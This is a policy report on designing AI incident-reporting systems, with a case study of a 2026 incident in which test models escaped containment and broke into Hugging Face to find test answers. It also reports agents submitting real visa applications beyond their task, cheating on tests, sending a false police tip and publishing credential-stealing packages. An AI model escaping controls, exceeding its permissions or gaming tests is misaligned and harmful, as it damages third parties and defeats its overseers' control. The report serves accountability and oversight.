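The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC deal with false reports by reviewing submissions before publishing them, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Their review is easier because most submissions are news stories that a journalist has already checked to some degree. A government portal would also receive private accounts of chatbot conversations. Its staff could ask for a copy of the conversation and, in serious cases, ask the company for its logs.

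Machine-written reports are a harder problem, since a language model can produce hundreds of plausible complaints in different styles. O'Brien and colleagues touch on this only by raising a question for later research about "sockpuppet" accounts, false identities that one person uses to look like several. Until someone finds a good answer, a recipient should treat the number of complaints as weak evidence and verify at least some of them before acting.

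Duplicates are less of a worry, since the AI Incident Database already groups reports of the same event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) also proposes the category of "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as one already recorded. Staff could add a new complaint to the existing entry without investigating from scratch. As with the wildlife reports, a duplicate may also contain details that the original lacked.

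### Dangerous details and legal risks

A report that explains how to get a model to design a virus could help someone make one. But a researcher with nowhere to report the finding may publish it, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues want a trusted private channel. Their proposed coordinator would collect only the information it needed to sort the report, excluding the model's design and training methods. It would also need very strong security, because the collected reports would be an obvious target for spies and criminals.

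Private reporting works best when the company can fix the problem. Wei and Heim note that developers can patch many security flaws, whereas unsafe behaviour in AI models is probabilistic and harder to remove. If researchers had to wait for a complete fix, they might never be able to publish. It would be fairer to let them publish after a deadline, with an extension where publication would clearly help an attacker.

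Researchers can also break the law by testing a model. For example, O'Brien and colleagues write that if a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it could be prosecuted under US secrecy laws. Making a controlled drug to check whether a model's instructions work can also be a crime. O'Brien and colleagues also noted in 2024 that many employees and contracted evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection.

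The usual way to protect people who file is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish those who report promptly and honestly. Gailmard and colleagues propose one that excludes wilful negligence and misconduct. Their comparison of 11 reporting systems suggests that outsiders often lack this protection. The FDA's systems give civil liability protection to healthcare providers who file voluntarily, and aviation's confidential system protects its filers. But the comparison lists no liability protection for people who report software flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, a cybersecurity body at Carnegie Mellon University, and no formal protection at the AI Incident Database.

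A government safe harbour would also need to bind companies. Otherwise a developer could still sue a researcher for breaking its terms of use, or close their account. The US government has some experience inviting researchers' reports about its own systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a platform, run by the federal cybersecurity agency, where researchers can report vulnerabilities to participating agencies.

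### Should filers have to give their names?

Fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons people do not report incidents. Wei and Heim found evidence that it also affects which kinds they report, so a system that requires names may collect a misleading sample. But investigators can't easily question someone they can't identify, and anonymous reports may be less reliable.

Wei and Heim think anonymity suits citizens and third parties when the aim is accountability, because these filers are not responsible for the incident and so are not using anonymity to escape blame. They suggest that some systems offer it as an option. Confidential filing, in which only the recipient knows the filer's name, would be a better default because it allows follow-up questions. The portal could give people who still refuse to share their name a case number and a private mailbox. Neither method fully protects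 filers, since a company may be able to work out who reported an incident from its details.

### One portal, several channels or the company first?

People who have never reported an AI incident will rarely know which agency to contact. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center solves this problem for other emergencies by taking reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and sending each to the right agency. O'Brien and colleagues favour a central recipient for AI incident reports for similar reasons, and add that it could apply one set of standards and spare companies from dealing with many agencies.

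Separate channels can help designers write better questions for each group of reporters or type of facility. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has three systems for different kinds of nuclear facility. But separate channels also fragment reporting. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and that this makes the data hard to combine. MedWatch avoids some of this fragmentation by offering different forms within one system.

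The company can often act fastest, and most users will file with it first anyway. But it also has a reason to play the problem down. O'Brien and colleagues describe AI companies with too few staff to handle reports, no clear place to send them and policies that exclude real incidents. They want developers to publish a reporting policy and typical response times, so that researchers know what to expect and are less likely to go public early.

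A single government portal with different forms for users and researchers looks like the best starting point. The public would have one place to file, and staff could move reports of dangerous capabilities into a more secure system. Companies should keep their own channels but be required to forward serious complaints to the government. People should also be able to report to the government without a company's permission and without waiting for its reply. The government would also need a duty to read the reports it receives. California's law imposes no such duty for public reports, which gives people little reason to file one.

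## Writing the form and handling what comes in

Staff can compare incident reports only if filers answer the same questions. In January 2025 CSET published a template of such questions for agencies to adapt to their own sectors. Companies would have to complete the full form, while voluntary filers could leave some of its fields blank.

### CSET's template

| Part of the form | What the filer enters |
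|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic and financial, reputational, public interest (such as infrastructure), human and fundamental rights, psychological |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as a malfunction; other factors, such as weak governance, missing safeguards or misuse |
| Severity factors | Whether victims can recover what they lost; how acute the harm was; whether one group suffered more; how many people it reached; how long it lasted; whether people could refuse or challenge the system's output; how often it happened |
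| Technical information | System card, model card and datasheet (standard documents on the system, the model and its training data) |
| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, location, filer, existing safeguards |
| Entities and individuals | The companies behind the system; the people affected, and whether they used it |
| Incident response | What the company did, such as shutting the system down |
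| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles |

One event can involve several kinds of harm. CSET's example is a shop's facial recognition system that disproportionately mistook women and Black, Latino and Asian customers for likely shoplifters. Such mistakes can violate their rights, distress them and cost them money.

CSET's researchers drew the template's fields from AI databases, policy documents, and seven reporting systems in other sectors. (The paper counts twelve AI sources, but its table lists fourteen.) None of the AI sources covered every field. The systems from other sectors were more thorough about near misses and about which safeguards were in place when something went wrong, so the template includes both. The paper doesn't describe a trial with real filers, and some fields look hard to complete. A small company may have no model card, and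 an ethical impact assessment could take longer than the rest of the form.

The public would get a shorter version covering the essentials, such as what happened, which AI system it involved and the circumstances.

The biggest omission is a severity scale. CSET lists seven factors but leaves combining them into a rating to later research. Hospitals and transport agencies grade harm from mild injury to death, and the grade helps them decide how to respond. In cybersecurity, a standard calculator scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Without something similar for AI, one agency might investigate an incident that another would file away.

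A scale built from these seven factors would also miss serious failures that hurt nobody. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. A report on this incident would leave most of the severity fields blank, even though the model acted on a live government system without anyone telling it to.

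The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their laws. It overlaps with CSET's form because CSET took its seven types of harm from earlier OECD work. The OECD's framework is more likely to become the common format, because the European Commission wants its reporting rules for high-risk systems to align with it.

### The Hugging Face incident

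In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an IAPS memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish.

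Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August:

- **26 May:** An AI agent first reaches the internet without permission. An internal team notices such access in late May.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, according to a letter to the company from a member of Congress, Casar (2026).
- **5 July:** After another alert, OpenAI opens a security incident and closes the gaps it knows about. Testing later resumes.
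- **11 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **19–20 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own models to the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role publicly.

OpenAI (2026) did not mention the May and June events in its first disclosure. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. IAPS's memo dates the escape to around 9 July, more than six weeks after the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI later reported. A reporting system that accepted only one report per incident would have kept the early, incomplete version.

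### Filling in the form

The table below shows how much of CSET's form the company, the victim and an outside researcher could each have completed. The answers are hypothetical and based on the public record.

| Field | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Near miss from late May; incident from 11 July | Incident | Incident, once public |
| Type of harm | Partly | Yes, including stolen data and credentials | From public statements only |
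| Mechanism | Yes, after investigating | How the attacker got in, but not why | No |
| Severity factors | How long the agents were active, and how many took part | Damage to its systems and users | No |
| Technical information | Yes | No | Not for the main model, which was internal |
| Context | Purpose of the test and its safeguards | Dates of the break-in and its own safeguards | Partly, once public |
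| People affected | Other services the models used | Its own users | Only if personally affected |
| Response | Its own | Its own | No |
| Ethical impact | Yes, but with a stake in the answer | Partly | Partly |

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held information that the other lacked, so an agency would have needed reports from both. Hugging Face could have filed first. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. An agency that received Hugging Face's report by 16 July could have asked the main AI developers to check their own systems, which might have saved several days.

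The exercise also reveals gaps in the form. It has fields for when an incident started and ended, but none for when the company detected it or told the victim. Another case that Hoefer describes shows why those dates matter. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, but the company didn't detect it until late September, and the police weren't told until early October. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, would also want to know what instructions and incentives the models had, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what safeguards would be in place before testing restarted. CSET's form has no specific field for any of these.

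Even the mechanism is open to dispute. OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour, such as cheating on tests and refusing to give up on impossible tasks, and its own failure to apply its usual safeguards. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes recent failures of this kind to faults in test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. A filer could tick both boxes on CSET's form, but an investigator would still have to work out how much each cause contributed.

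### When would each design have produced a report?

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer explains, it covers any "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines control near misses and sets up channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies.

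The dates below continue the exercise. They assume that each proposal had been in force in 2026.

| Design | Likely first report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | Officials said the incident fell below the threshold |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | By 25 July | Five days from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection |
| CSET's mandatory reporting | Late May at the earliest; 5 July more realistically | Near misses count |
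| The voluntary hub | Any time from late May, or never | An OpenAI engineer could have written in |
| IAPS's reports on internal use | 9 June at the earliest; 19 July if counted from the July alert | Developers have 14 days to update a safety case |
| Ortega's national security case | 21 July, if at all | It covers only released models, and one of those involved came out on 9 July |
| A channel for victims | By 16 July | Hugging Face knew enough to file |
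| The October guidance | Late May, if OpenAI chose to report | The agents had got round a control |

The May and June dates are optimistic because they depend on OpenAI having understood what its staff had seen. An internal team noticed the unauthorised access in late May, but the managers who handled the July alert did not grasp its significance. A duty to report near misses would therefore have worked only if the company also had clear rules for escalating warnings. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules.

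A report on 5 July would have arrived six days before the attack. That is very little time for a government office to understand a technical problem, and most of the designs would not let the office stop the tests. The duty to report might have helped more by making someone at OpenAI work out what the alert meant before testing resumed.

A California executive order directs state officials to recommend a new definition of "critical safety incident" that covers loss of control of this kind. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) suggests making events such as an autonomous cyberattack reportable whether or not they do harm. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting by failing to look for them.

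### Underreporting in Europe

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but it may not have had to, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a LawAI analysis by Bastians and Herbosch (2026). Of the harms that make an incident "serious" under the Act, only serious harm to property could plausibly apply. "Property" there seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

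Lawmakers wrote that definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has tried to fill the gap by including "serious cybersecurity breaches" in its guidelines. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed also includes them. Bastians and Herbosch find this reading convincing because the duty exists to tell the regulator about serious risks, but courts do not have to follow that reading.

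Which models the Act covers is also unclear. It applies mainly to models on the EU market, but a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a proper report then had to cover the internal model too. An attack by internal models alone might never have to be reported.

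They point to two other cases. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no official report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The second case is a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office, so this case is weaker evidence of underreporting.

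Reports can also come late. OpenAI agents spent two months posting messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. So outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its duty to report "without undue delay".

Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count, and to clarify when near misses do. They also suggest extending the duty to internal models that have a substantial impact in the EU, and treating companies that report all their incidents more leniently. Leniency will not persuade a company to report an incident it expects nobody to discover, so the AI Office would also need other ways to find out, such as reports from victims.

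### What IAPS asked of Congress

Companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out, as Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*. Covino and colleagues want Congress to develop standard rules for incidents involving internal models, specifying what a report must contain, who receives it and when it is due. They also want federal and state agencies to have more capacity to verify and assess the reports.

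They also drafted questions for Congress to ask OpenAI, including whether it or Hugging Face found the breach first, what data the models took and whether OpenAI still uses those models internally. Their most useful question, meant for the whole industry, is how many times in the past year a company's internal models went beyond their authorised limits and how many of those events the company disclosed. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the Hugging Face incident was a rare failure or an unusually visible example of a common one.

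Members of Congress have asked similar questions, with limited success. In a July letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the chair and ranking member of the cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing. Casar sent OpenAI a list of questions in August and complained in September that many remained unanswered, including how often its models had exceeded their limits. OpenAI had by then published a detailed technical report, but it chose which questions to answer.

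### Sorting and investigating reports

The recipient first has to decide which reports are urgent. The deadlines in the EU's template for general-purpose models do some of this sorting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Since a death is worse than most cyberattacks, the order seems to reflect how quickly the harm could spread. Companies must then send updates every four weeks.

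Reports alone rarely explain why an incident happened. CSET therefore recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The agency's investigators would examine how people used and relied on the system, which safeguards failed and how many people the incident exposed to harm. They might also find similar unreported cases.

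The Hugging Face incident shows why independence matters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent at OpenAI. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But the review covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first breach in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Casar also objects that the investigators could not see all of the models' output. A public agency with legal powers could choose which dates to investigate and demand the missing records.

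GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must keep. LawAI wants California to be able to compel testimony, examine the systems and publish its findings, and wants developers to preserve evidence for five years. Preserving evidence is cheap compared with a new agency, and investigators can do little without the company's logs.

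### Passing the lessons on

A report about one company's model may reveal a weakness that another company's model shares. California's law lets officials share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. It does not let them warn other developers, according to LawAI, and it is unclear whether they can tell other states. GovAI wants lessons to reach the whole industry. An agency could share these lessons by describing the failure and how to prevent it, without naming the company.

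Washington could easily create the opposite problem of too many recipients. Besides the three agencies behind the October guidance, a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Wei and Heim found that federal cybersecurity reporting is already fragmented in this way. A single form that all the AI recipients accepted would spare companies the same fragmentation.

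Sharing across borders is harder. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. In 2026, IAPS proposed a channel through which the United States and China could notify each other of AI incidents. Neither government is likely to give the other a model card, so a workable notice would probably contain much less than CSET's form: what the system did, whether it is still active and whom to call.
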